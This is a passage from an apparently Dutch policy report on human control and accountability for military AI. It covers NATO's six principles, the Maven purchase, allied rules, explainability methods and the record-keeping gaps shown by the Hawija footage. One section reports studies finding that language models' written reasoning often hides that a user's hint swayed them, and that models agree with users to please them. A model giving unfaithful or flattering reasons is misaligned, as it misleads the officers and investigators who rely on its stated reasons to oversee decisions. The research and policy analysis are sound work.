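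Jurriaan van Diggelen, the TNO researcher who leads the lab, developed methods for such cases with three colleagues in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023). In their approach, several people exercise control over a longer period, both before and during the operation. Their "team design patterns" show the options for how people and machines divide the work and when one hands over to the other. In a case study, they used the methods to work out how soldiers and robots could cooperate in a search-and-rescue task.

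This approach combines Ekelhof's focus on the whole process with a concrete design for the moments when a person must step in. A designer could apply it to the truck case by asking who checks the traffic before launch, what makes the munition alert the operator, and what happens if nobody responds. The team in the search-and-rescue study was hypothetical, so the study could not measure whether soldiers in such a team would catch more of the machine's errors.

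## NATO's principles of responsible use and their Dutch application

Dutch units fight alongside allies whose machines and rules may differ from their own. In October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy, NATO's defence ministers adopted six Principles of Responsible Use as a common minimum for artificial intelligence. All 30 countries then in NATO signed on. The full strategy is not public, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, but NATO released a summary that contains the principles. Releasing even a summary was unusual for the alliance. "We try to keep secrets a lot," said David van Weel, the NATO official who presented it and later became Dutch foreign minister, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO's Plan to Grow Trust in Military AI*.

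In the summary, NATO and its members commit to the principles for every AI application that they develop and consider for deployment.

| Principle | The commitment, in short | What it raises in the truck case |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law | Did the unit do everything feasible to verify the target? |
| Responsibility and accountability | Appropriate judgement and care, and clear human responsibility | Who answers for trusting the classifier? |
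| Explainability and traceability | AI that is appropriately understandable and transparent, with procedures to review it | Can anyone find out why the classifier took a truck for a launcher? |
| Reliability | Explicit, well-defined uses, and testing throughout the system's life | Did anyone test the classifier on civilian trucks? |
| Governability | Appropriate interaction between people and machine, and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves | Were ten seconds enough to abort the attack? |
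| Bias mitigation | Steps to minimise unintended bias in systems and data | Did the training images include the kinds of truck common in that region? |

The first principle gives a country no new duties. NATO calls the principles a "baseline" and states that they do not change existing obligations, so the laws of war would protect the people in the truck even without the principles. Anything new has to come from the other five, and for accountability mainly from the second and third.

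### Who decides what is appropriate

Under NATO's accountability principle, AI applications will be developed and used with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". The principle does not specify whether the engineer, the buyer, the commander or the operator must exercise this care. The AI principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020 also use the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but they assign that duty to the department's personnel.

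"Appropriate" is a reasonable word for rules that cover both a Goalkeeper at sea and a munition over a busy road, but the public summary does not identify who decides what is appropriate in each case. By default, each country decides for its own weapons, and NATO decides for the systems it buys itself. In the truck case, the Dutch ministry would therefore judge whether its own ten seconds were appropriate, and no ally could overrule it.

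On a stronger reading, "clear human responsibility" would require someone to record before an attack which person answers for which decision. The planner, the commander and the operator could then not each assume that one of the others had checked the traffic. On a weaker reading, it is enough if an inquiry can afterwards name a person responsible for the deaths, who could easily be the operator. The stated purpose, "to ensure accountability", favours the stronger reading, since people who learn of their responsibility only after a strike had no reason to prepare an account of it. Neither reading provides for a forum that would ask for that account.

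The traceability principle has a different weakness. Despite its name, it doesn't mention records that would let people trace what a system did in combat. It covers understanding, transparency and review, including "verification, assessment and validation" by NATO or its members. The equivalent American principle at least includes auditable methods and documentation. An ally could meet NATO's wording by letting engineers examine a system's classifier before the purchase, without keeping any of the images it classified in combat.

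### The plans of 2022 and 2024

A year after the strategy, NATO (2022) published a summary of its Autonomy Implementation Plan, which applies the six principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems". This wording seems to exclude a gun that fires at anything within fixed speed and course limits, although the laws of war cover it.

Under the plan, NATO also aligns itself with eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed in 2019. Under one of these principles, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. This is more direct than anything in NATO's own list, but NATO's summary omits it and mentions only that humanitarian law applies in full and that the convention is a suitable framework for the subject.

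The plan's goals include a shared understanding of what autonomous systems are, and the ability to deploy them together while allies "effectively manage different levels of autonomy". NATO thus accepted from the start that these levels would differ. The summary sets no upper limit on autonomy and no procedure for resolving disagreements between allies about such a limit.

The revised AI strategy of July 2024 kept the six principles. NATO revised the strategy largely in response to generative AI, and said it was vital to use such technology "as soon as possible" where applicable. To support responsible use, the revision added assessment templates, review processes and the beginnings of an alliance-wide system for testing AI, built on a network of test centres. It also listed accountability in human-machine teams among the issues that "merit NATO's attention", which suggests that the second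 principle had not settled the matter.

The revision sets firmer goals for adopting AI than for using it responsibly. Members are to take "measurable steps" to integrate AI into their forces through NATO's defence planning, the process through which the alliance tells each country what to contribute. For responsible use, the aim is a "growing range" of standards and tools. A defence minister can therefore expect NATO to ask how much AI the forces have adopted, but NATO has no comparable measure of how well they control it.

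### The Review Board and its certification standard

To turn the principles into practice, NATO set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022. Each member nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. According to the founding summary by NATO (2022), the work is meant to proceed as follows:

1. The board writes toolkits, which are practical guides to responsible AI.
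2. Project owners in NATO's own commands and agencies periodically assess their own projects against the six principles.
3. Those commands and agencies comply with a certification standard "once issued".
4. Member states may use the same material for their national forces if they wish.

The third step would not bind the Dutch army even if the standard existed, because it concerns systems that NATO itself owns. It would apply to software in a NATO headquarters but not to the munition in the truck case.

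The board planned a process standard, which examines whether a team defined the system's use, tested the system and recorded the results. A product standard would set a limit on the system's performance, such as the share of trucks that a classifier may mistake for launchers. The choice makes sense for an alliance with many kinds of AI, because a tolerable error rate depends on the task. A good process standard might still have helped the four civilians if it had made the supplier explain why its test images contained no trucks.

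Self-assessment is harder to defend because project owners, who know their systems best, also want their projects to go ahead. NATO describes the board as a "forum", meaning a place where allies exchange views. It is hardly a forum in Bovens's sense, since the founding summary gives it no power to stop a project. The summary also instructs the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI".

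On 7 February 2023 the board met to start work on the certification standard. NATO (2023) announced that the standard would be ready by the end of that year and would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability. Accountability is not on that list, perhaps because it is harder to test a chain of command than a machine.

There is no public sign that the board ever issued the standard. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a May 2024 presentation by an adviser at NATO headquarters, lists the alliance's milestones in this field since 2021 without mentioning it. The list consists mostly of strategies and plans, so the omission alone proves little. The revised strategy from two months later is better evidence, because in it NATO wrote that it still had to improve its understanding of certification and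 develop "a baseline recommendation of best practices". The board may have finished an internal version since then. But NATO had promised that the standard would help industry and build public trust, and an unpublished standard could do little to build that trust.

NATO had models to draw on, including a library of interactive online guides to responsible AI that the Pentagon built for its programme managers during the Biden administration. Breaking Defense reported that versions for allies had appeared or were on the way.

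### The purchase of Maven

The largest public test of the principles so far is the Maven Smart System, decision-support software rather than a weapon, which NATO bought from the American company Palantir on 25 March 2025. In *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the alliance's communications and information agency (NCIA) lists intelligence, targeting, planning and faster decisions among the system's uses, and describes AI applications ranging from machine learning to large language models. NATO's operational command uses the system, and NATO's Joint Warfare Centre calls it the alliance's first command and control system for warfighting with AI in *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025).

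NATO took only six months from stating the requirement to signing the contract, and it bought the system from Palantir without a competition, a spokesperson for the command's headquarters told Janes (2025). The price was secret at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), a digest of a Euronews report, puts the price at 480 million euros and says the system reached full operating capability in June 2026.

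NCIA's announcement contains the words "safely and securely" but does not mention the six principles, the Review Board or the risk assessment that the 2021 strategy promises before NATO deploys AI. A press release would not normally include such an assessment, and NATO may well have a classified one, but nobody outside the alliance can tell whether the project's owner carried one out, who read it, or whether it changed the system. The public information bears on three of the principles.

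NATO's reliability principle requires explicit and well-defined uses. The headquarters' spokesperson told Janes that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine member states. This is some evidence that it works, but those countries use it for their own tasks, with their own data and staff. In a later Janes report, Vice Admiral Morley of NATO was more cautious. The software was already running at two headquarters, one of them in the Dutch town of Brunssum, when he said, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." He wanted AI to support decisions within clear limits, but it is hard to define a system's uses well if its users have only begun to understand what it can do.

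Speed is the issue for judgement and care. Jessica Dorsey, a university lecturer quoted in Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), finds Maven's pace worrying. American forces used it on a large scale in the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, which she notes hit 5,000 targets in 96 hours. That averages one every 69 seconds, but individual decisions may have taken longer, because many officers work in parallel and may have prepared some of the targets months earlier. To judge whether the care was appropriate, an outsider would need to know how long a person spent on each target and how often that person rejected the software's proposal. NATO could publish such averages for its own exercises without revealing any targets.

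In October 2026, Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, told Reuters that neither the company nor the American government could switch off NATO's Maven. He was responding to fears of dependence on the United States, after Ukraine accused Washington of slowing its satellite internet. His assurance does not cover the principle of governability, which concerns whether NATO's own staff can disengage the software when it misbehaves and then continue without it.

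NATO has an office that people can hold to account for introducing the software. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* names Colonel Arnel David as director of a Task Force Maven. But the commander remains responsible for any target that someone approves with the software's help.

France and Germany opted out of using Maven in their own forces, according to Fox and Lion, while the Netherlands was still evaluating it in July 2026, according to Kort.news. A Dutch officer posted to Brunssum may therefore work with Maven before the Dutch government has decided whether its own forces should use it.

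### American, British and Dutch rules

National rules on autonomy in weapons are more specific than NATO's and vary by country. The American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. The British defence ministry's main text is JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI that puts the ministry's earlier ethical principles into effect. The Netherlands has no single equivalent, and its position is spread across letters to parliament, the AI strategy and the procedure for reviewing new weapons.

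| | United States | United Kingdom | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the main text covers | Autonomy in weapons | All AI in defence | Separate texts for weapons and for AI |
| Required human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Human involvement that suits the context | Human judgement, with a degree of control that depends on the situation |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Allowed, subject to conditions | Rejected if they lack meaningful human involvement | The government supports an international ban |
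| Check inside the ministry | Senior officials approve many such weapons before development and again before fielding | Senior officers for responsible AI in each part of the ministry | A legal committee reviews new weapons for the minister |

The three countries' positions in the second row are closer than their diplomats suggest, because each lets the amount of human involvement depend on the circumstances. Oktenli (2026) notes in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that official American guidance describes its standard as deliberately flexible, and that the United States rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which NATO's expert bodies have used. The Dutch ministers declined to define that phrase in 2022. The three countries disagree more clearly about what to prohibit.

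The last row may matter more for accountability than the third. The American directive is the most permissive about weapons, but it requires named senior officials to approve them. It exempts some systems from this review, including operator-supervised ones that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. A munition that searches 25 square kilometres for launchers does not fit that exemption, so an American version of the truck case would probably leave a document showing who approved the weapon and on what conditions. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which raises the question of how often that happens in wartime.

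The British arrangement is lighter. The senior officers belong to the organisation they watch, but the UK Ministry of Defence publishes reports on their work, such as *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The Dutch ministry could copy this at little cost, and it would give members of parliament a regular occasion to ask questions.

Written rules also depend on governments continuing to support them. The Tallinn think tank ICDS (2026) argues that American policy under the second Trump administration has abandoned many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy, and that the Pentagon now prioritises speed. European allies had assumed that weapons bought from the United States would continue to comply with the shared principles. If that assumption no longer holds, the Dutch defence ministry has to check compliance itself or write its demands into the contract.

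### Two allies in one chain of attack

These differences cause little trouble as long as each country fires its own weapons at targets it found itself. But NATO is planning a network on which one ally's sensor can cue another ally's weapon. In Oktenli's example of such a network, one country requires a person to authorise every attack, a second allows autonomous attacks within an area approved beforehand, and a third treats the same action as routine self-defence. The machines act before anyone has settled which rule applies, so a cautious ally may discover afterwards that it took part in a strike its own rules forbade.

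In a variation on the truck case, suppose a Dutch drone labels the truck a launcher, and the brigade's network passes the target to another country's munition. The Dutch government permits such attacks only if an operator can veto them. The other country requires no operator once a commander has approved the area. Oktenli names three parties who might be accountable for the deaths.

| Candidate | Reason to hold it to account | What it could reply |
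|---|---|---|
| The country that fired | Its munition killed the four civilians | Its rules allowed the attack, and the wrong label came from the Dutch drone |
| The Netherlands, which supplied the data | Without its drone there would have been no attack | No Dutch soldier decided to fire |
| The commander whose network settings fixed the limit | The settings let the munition attack without a veto | A brigade commander cannot rewrite an ally's national rules |

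Oktenli writes that nobody has designated one of these in advance. That is true of individuals, but the country that fired still answers for its own forces, whatever information they received through the network. A state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act can also be responsible for its help. The difficulty is more practical, because a Dutch investigator would need another country's records to establish what data its munition received and what the munition did, and that country may refuse to share them.

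Oktenli argues that a coalition commander cannot settle such conflicts in time, because autonomous systems exist to act faster than a commander can decide, whereas NATO's targeting process proceeds from one commander's decision to the next. He has a point about the last seconds before a strike, but someone still chose to connect the munition to the network and launch it. Allies already restrict how a coalition may use their troops, and in the Chora case the Netherlands could have vetoed the use of its forces. Such a veto can work for an autonomous munition if an officer exercises it before launch. It fails when the network assigns each target to the nearest available weapon, because nobody knows at launch whose data the munition will act on.

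Oktenli proposes four measures:

1. Each country declares its limit in a form that machines can read.
2. The shared system applies the strictest limit that any participant has declared.
3. The system records which limit it applied at the moment of action.
4. Allies rehearse disagreements about limits in their exercises.

Under the second measure, the network in the example would have held fire until an operator with a veto was available. This protects the cautious ally but lets one country delay all the others, even when missiles are on their way. The rule therefore needs an exception for self-defence. The third country in Oktenli's example would then invoke that exception for the attack the first country wanted to prevent, so the dispute would shift to what counts as self-defence.

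The first measure has the useful side effect of making a government decide whether "appropriate levels of human judgment" means a person's approval for each target, a certain number of seconds in which to veto an attack, or only an approved area, because no programmer can enter the phrase itself as a setting. Governments may dislike that, partly because an enemy who learned the settings could exploit them. The third measure is the least demanding because it restricts no attack, and it would allow a later inquiry to establish which country's rule let the munition fire.

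### What the Dutch ministry has built on the principles

The main Dutch document is Ministerie van Defensie's *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027*, which covers uses of AI from maintenance forecasts to unmanned systems. It repeats the government's support for a weapons ban and for regulating weapons with autonomous features that the ban would not cover. Under the strategy, people remain responsible for setting a mission's goals and the legal and ethical limits within which the systems work. Like the "wider loop" of 2015, this does not require a person to approve each target.

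The ministry undertakes to develop several instruments that bear on accountability:

- a set of norms against which an audit can test algorithms;
- guidelines for documenting how an algorithm works, which choices its makers made and how staff use it;
- norms for explainability and transparency;
- better supervision of the use of algorithms.

The first two go further than NATO's text. The traceability principle does not include a record of how staff use an algorithm, and an audit can involve someone other than the project's owner if the auditor comes from outside the project. The ministry also wants to agree with suppliers, at the time of purchase, that it can export all data from their systems. This might be the most valuable clause for the truck case, because an investigator could then obtain the munition's data without relying on the foreign supplier's goodwill.

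The ministry acknowledges in the strategy that it had not yet embedded roles and responsibilities for data and AI in the organisation, and that the ownership of data and responsibility for their quality were still open to discussion. NATO's members had promised "clear human responsibility" two years earlier. If nobody is certain who is responsible for the quality of the images used to train a classifier, it will be hard to determine afterwards who should have noticed that trucks were missing from them.

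The ministry's progress is also hard to follow. The milestones are in a separate roadmap, which the ministry keeps revising and left out of the published strategy. Outsiders cannot carry out the audit themselves either, because the Ministerie van Defensie publishes its algorithms only in outline and withholds technical details. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of the January 2026 committee debate, Van Lanschot of the CDA asked how the ministry monitors its use of AI and tests it against the laws of war. Belhirch of D66 asked which auditability and transparency requirements apply to companies that work with the ministry, and whether its tenders expressly protect international law and human rights. A finished and published set of norms would largely have answered these questions.

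In March 2025 the Netherlands presented a blueprint to help defence organisations put responsible AI policy into practice. It did so at a conference of RAISE, a dialogue platform run by the UN's institute for disarmament research. *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Ministeries van Defensie en Buitenlandse Zaken, 2025), a letter to parliament of 15 December, mentions the blueprint in one sentence and does not describe its contents. The Dutch blueprint is separate from the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text on military AI that 61 countries signed in Seoul in September 2024.

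A blueprint for defence organisations could specify what NATO's principles leave out, such as which official has to do what, and when. Members of parliament could also use it to assess the ministry that wrote it, by asking which of the recommended steps the Dutch forces have taken themselves. The letter does not contain enough information for them to do this.

### Can anyone enforce them?

Flexible principles have advantages. NATO decides by consensus, and its members do not agree on whether to use the phrase "meaningful human control", so a strict text might have failed or lost US support. A single limit would also make little sense for software that ranges from maintenance forecasts to target recognition. When generative AI arrived, NATO revised its strategy without having to change the six principles. Dutch buyers can also ask suppliers from any allied country the same six questions, one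 for each principle.

Critics can reasonably object that almost no one could establish a breach of the principles. A system that its users cannot switch off would violate governability, and a classifier that nobody tested would violate reliability. But in most disputes, the party concerned can argue that its level of care was appropriate, and no body has the authority to rule otherwise. Project owners assess themselves, and the Review Board only gives advice, which allies can choose whether to follow. The missed deadline for the certification standard makes this worse, because the standard was the only instrument NATO's own agencies were supposed to comply with.

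Defenders of the principles can argue that enforcement is the job of national governments, not NATO, and that governments can make the principles binding through contracts, military orders and courts. The Dutch ministry could define reliability as a maximum error rate on civilian trucks and refuse any munition that exceeds it. A commander's order could name the officer who accepts the remaining risk and must answer for it under military discipline. On this view, the vagueness of the six principles does no harm if someone turns them into specific requirements.

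This answer works for a country that fills in the list, but it offers no protection against an ally that shares a network with the Dutch brigade and leaves the list blank. NATO could do more about this without settling how much autonomy is acceptable. For decades its members have agreed on detailed standards for equipment such as ammunition, where anyone can check whether a cartridge fits. NATO could also require members to keep the sensor images of every attack for a fixed number of years and to show them to any ally whose data contributed to the attack. Compliance would be almost as easy to check.

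## Explaining and recording what a system did

An investigator of the truck strike would want to know what the munition did and why its classifier labelled the truck a launcher. The strike is traceable if records show what happened, and the label is explainable if a person can also understand how the classifier produced it from the image.

Armed forces can have an explanation of what a system did without a record of it, or a record without an explanation. A Goalkeeper gun fires at fast objects flying towards its ship, so any crew member can explain why it fired, but without saved radar data, nobody can establish what it fired at. A munition could store every camera image and every value its neural network calculated, and engineers might still not understand why the network classified an object as a launcher.

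NATO combines explanation and record-keeping in one principle. *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (2024) goes further and says that accountability for weapon systems is possible only if decisions "can be explained and traced back to their underlying logic". That claim is too strong, since the Dutch state lost the Chora case over missing records of a human decision, and no opaque software was involved. Record-keeping is also more urgent than explanation, because engineers with the saved image and the right version of the software can look for an explanation years later, but no method of explanation can replace a lost image.

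### Ways to explain a classifier's output

A classifier turns the pixels of an image into a score for each label it knows, and normally picks the label with the highest score. Engineers can explain the result in several ways:

- A saliency map highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the label. One way to make such a map is to cover the image patch by patch and measure how far the score for "launcher" falls each time.
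- An explanation by example shows the training images that the network treats as most similar to the new one.
- A confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, indicates how strongly the classifier favours its label.
- A surrogate model is a simpler program, such as a short decision tree, that engineers build to imitate the classifier.

Suppose the truck was carrying long pipes. A saliency map might highlight the pipes, but the operator could only guess that the classifier had mistaken them for a missile tube. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, points out that these maps show which parts of an image the classifier used but not how it used them. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two maps of the same photograph of a dog look almost identical, although one shows the evidence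 that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other shows the evidence that it is a flute.

A saliency map also depends on the question it is meant to answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes between explaining a label by itself and explaining it in contrast to an alternative. Wheels and a long chassis are evidence for a launcher, but trucks have them too. An operator with a veto needs to know which features distinguish the launcher from a truck.

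An investigator might learn more from the most similar training images. If they all show launchers and none shows a truck with pipes, the supplier may have left such trucks out of its data. A confidence score of 0.9 is easy to interpret only if tests have shown that about 90 of every 100 objects with that score are launchers. A surrogate is readable, but Marijan (2025) warns in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that it only approximates the original. She cites scholars who call the result an "ersatz understanding".

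### Better decisions or more trust

Müller reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, of which 47 compared people's performance with and without an explanation. Of these 47, 55% found a benefit, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect. The figures overlap because one study can report different results for different tasks or measures.

In tasks where people had to judge the image itself, as an operator with a veto does, the maps helped mostly when the AI was right. When a map highlights a sensible part of the image, people tend to infer that the label is correct. In several studies, participants shown maps agreed with the AI more often without becoming more accurate, and in one, maps led medical experts to see disease in normal images. Some studies also found that maps slowed people down, which is a serious problem when the operator has ten seconds.

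Few of these studies tested conditions similar to targeting. At least 62% used laypeople as participants, and fewer than one in ten used experts in the kind of image shown. Almost half reported no statistical analysis. Müller left out studies that tested only examples, so her review does not show whether examples work better.

Saliency maps may be more useful to testers than to operators, because benefits were more common in tasks about the AI itself, such as predicting when it would be wrong. Even in those tasks, the help can be small. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that the maps taught participants about some features the network was sensitive to, but gave them very little help in predicting its output for new images, which a commander needs to do when choosing a search area.

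Explanations in words can have a similar effect. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which fluent, detailed reasons from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendation was wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) studied people who could question an AI assistant about its advice. They relied on it too much, partly because they trusted it more and felt they understood it better. Participants who objectively understood which features mattered performed better, so the danger is mainly in feeling that one understands without actually understanding.

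As a remedy, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends asking users why the system's advice might be wrong. Like other forms of active checking, this suits a headquarters planning a strike for the next day better than an operator who has ten seconds to decide.

### Reasons written by a language model

Decision-support software now includes language models, which can write out reasons for a proposal. Many models also produce a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before they answer. The text is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

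Researchers often test faithfulness with hints:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask it again, adding a hint such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. If the model switches to B, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates at which these models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. When the hint was an opinion that the model could agree with to please the person who held it, the average rate was 53.9%.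 An officer who types "I think this is a command post, do you agree?" gives the model a hint of that kind.

Which text the officer reads also matters. By a count of keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. An officer who sees only the answer would miss most of these acknowledgements, so an army that wants to reconstruct a decision should store the chain of thought too. The exact percentages are uncertain, because in another analysis of the same cases, Young found that three ways of classifying the reasoning gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

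More recent work suggests that the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. It also reports that some reasoning is "performative", because the model keeps producing text long after it has settled on an answer. The written reasons for an easy proposal may therefore be less reliable than those for a long calculation.

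*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes other tests of the stated reasons, in which researchers remove the reasoning, insert a mistake into it or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes another test that staff officers could run themselves, in which they change the factor that the model identified as decisive and ask again. For example, if the software proposes a building as a target because of radio traffic, they delete the radio traffic from the input. If the software still proposes the building, the radio traffic was not decisive.

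Young found large differences between models in how often they give misleading reasons, so an army should measure this for each model it buys. The results come from exam questions, so they cannot show how often a targeting system would give misleading reasons.

### What the commander must be told

Before launching the munition, a commander mainly needs to know how often its alarms will be right. That depends on both the classifier and the mix of vehicles in the area. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 vehicles there are launchers, and the classifier finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles.

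| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the area | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Flagged as launchers | 9.5 | 19.8 | 29.3 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 970.2 | 970.7 |

Of the 29.3 alarms, 9.5 (32%) are correct. The supplier could truthfully say that its classifier labels 98% of all vehicles correctly, even though about two out of three alarms are false. A commander who hears only the 98% figure would badly misjudge the risk.

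With the same classifier, the result changes greatly with the number of launchers:

| Launchers among 1,000 vehicles | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 20.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 18.0 | 84% |

The operator's veto helps, but perhaps not enough. If operators stop half of the false alarms and none of the true ones, 9.9 false alarms and 9.5 true ones remain in the original example, so more than half of the attacks would still hit the wrong vehicle.

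A stricter setting could help more. Wood assumes that armies acting in good faith will set such systems cautiously and accept missing some targets. If a stricter threshold found only 80% of the launchers but flagged just 0.1% of the other vehicles, it would produce 8 true alarms and about 1 false one. The commander would miss one or two more launchers but avoid nearly 19 false alarms.

A briefing before launch should therefore cover:

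- how many launchers and other vehicles the unit expects in the area;
- both error rates, and the terrain and vehicles on which testers measured them;
- the resulting share of alarms that will be right;
- how many false alarms operators stopped in exercises;
- what a stricter setting would miss.

The calculation counts each vehicle once, but a munition that circles for half an hour may scan the same truck many times and could mislabel it each time.

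### The record an investigator would need

*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), guidance from an American national commission, says that if a soldier's use of an AI-enabled weapon breaks the laws of war, a military tribunal should be able to re-create what happened from audit trails. It says that audit trails make systems more expensive but that the cost is a necessary investment. For the truck case, the audit trail would need at least seven items.

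| Record | What it could settle | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Whether the truck looked like a launcher | The munition, and the ground station if the link worked |
| Software version | Which classifier was running, and whether it repeats the mistake | The supplier and the ministry |
| Confidence scores | Whether "truck" came a close second | The munition and the ground station |
| Settings | Who chose the area, the search time and the threshold for an attack | The Dutch unit |
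| Operator display | What the operator could see | The ground station |
| Timing | When the alarm arrived, and how long the veto was open | The munition and the ground station |
| Orders | What the commander approved, and which warnings and traffic estimates were available | The Dutch unit and the brigade headquarters |

It is easy to overlook what the operator's display showed. The munition may have taken a sharp picture that reached the screen as a small blur, and an investigator who sees only the original would judge the operator too harshly. Similarly, if the alarm took three seconds to arrive, the operator had seven seconds instead of ten, but investigators can establish this only if the clocks in the munition and the ground station are synchronized.

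No single organisation holds the whole record, so an investigator would need the cooperation of a Dutch unit, a NATO headquarters and a foreign company, each of which could have reasons to withhold information. The ministry could reduce this dependence by collecting a complete copy soon after every attack.

### The Hawija footage

Even complete records are useless to an inquiry if nobody can find them. The morning after the Dutch air strike on Hawija in June 2015, which killed at least 70 civilians, a Dutch F-16 filmed the damage. A commission of inquiry repeatedly asked for this footage, and in November 2022 the defence ministry replied that it had been overwritten. The commission published its report in January 2025 without having seen the footage.

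That March, questions from the newspaper *de Volkskrant* prompted a new search. Within days, the Dutch Ministry of Defence found the footage on a system at Leeuwarden air base.

Commissie Brouwer's *Onderzoeksrapport naar de teruggevonden F-16 videobeelden Hawija (Irak)* (2026) reconstructs what happened to F-16 footage from Hawija. An F-16 records its three cockpit displays on a removable disk, and a later flight's recording overwrites it. The unit's rules required pilots to save the footage from one minute before to one minute after each use of a weapon, in a fixed folder and within 24 hours. The rules did not cover flights that only inspected the damage, but someone saved 4 minutes and 25 seconds of footage from such a flight in the attack's folder.

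Copies of that folder went to several places, including Leeuwarden, where nobody organised the archive at the time. A compilation for the coalition's headquarters also included 26 seconds of the footage. The ministry later showed the compilation to successive ministers and gave it to investigators, but nobody recognised what it contained.

Commissie Brouwer found no sign that anyone had withheld the footage on purpose, according to the Ministerie van Defensie's letter to parliament, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026). The minister accepted the commission's advice to make archiving more professional. The government's information inspectorate, Inspectie Overheidsinformatie en Erfgoed, is also examining how the ministry archives its missions. *Missiearchivering*, the first part of that work, assessed the ministry's instructions, which the ministry is rewriting.

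These were crewed aircraft, but the same problems could affect a munition's log. The log needs a fixed place, a recognisable name and someone responsible for keeping it. The rule about saving one minute before and after an attack would also be too narrow for the truck case, because it would discard most of the half-hour search, including the records of any other trucks the classifier had wrongly flagged or correctly ignored.

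### Lost links, tampering and secrecy

The munition in the truck case destroys its memory when it explodes, unlike an F-16, which returns with its disk. The munition can send its images to the ground station before it explodes, but only if the enemy does not jam the link. The army could program it to break off an attack when it cannot send a final image. This would preserve the evidence, but like any rule that stops an attack when the link fails, it would help an enemy with a jammer.

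A second argument for the rule on breaking off is that it can protect civilians as well as evidence. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) discusses a drone that normally identifies targets with its own camera, a human operator and other intelligence. If it loses its links and has only the camera, it may no longer have sufficient grounds for an attack and may have to withdraw.

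If the images are lost, investigators can still use a stored copy of the software and settings to run the same classifier on images of hundreds of similar trucks and count its mistakes. They would learn how likely the error was, but not what the camera recorded that day.

Tampering is a risk because the people who hold the records may be the ones the records incriminate. In the Hawija inquiry, Commissie Brouwer learned from the video-editing program's log files which user accounts had produced the clips. A digital fingerprint is a stronger safeguard. It is a short code calculated from a file, and it no longer matches if someone alters the file. If the ground station immediately sent a recording's fingerprint to the Marechaussee, the unit could not later change the recording unnoticed.

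A fingerprint cannot show that the data was accurate when it was recorded. In another of Devitt's examples, an enemy secretly manipulates the data feed to a tank crew. A secure log would preserve the false data, so investigators also need evidence from outside the system, such as satellite images or witnesses.

Secrecy limits who can use the record. Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, towards a military's own personnel, from external transparency, towards others. She expects outside evaluation of military AI to remain difficult, partly because details of how a system works could help an enemy interfere with it. But some items are less sensitive than others, and a picture of the burning truck would reveal far less than the threshold for an attack.

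The Dutch F-16 unit made tactical information on its clips unreadable before sending them to the coalition's headquarters. The ministry could do the same before sharing sensitive images with a civil court or relatives, provided that an independent person compares the edited copy with the original.

### Is explanation worth requiring?

Wood argues that soldiers need to predict when a weapon will fail more than they need to know why. They can learn to predict failures by training with that particular system, as a handler gets to know a dog. If nobody supervises the weapon, an explanation has no reader during the attack. When someone does supervise it, a short explanation may leave out what matters and a full one takes too long. Wood also fears that explanations will tempt armies to put people with only general training in charge of unfamiliar systems.

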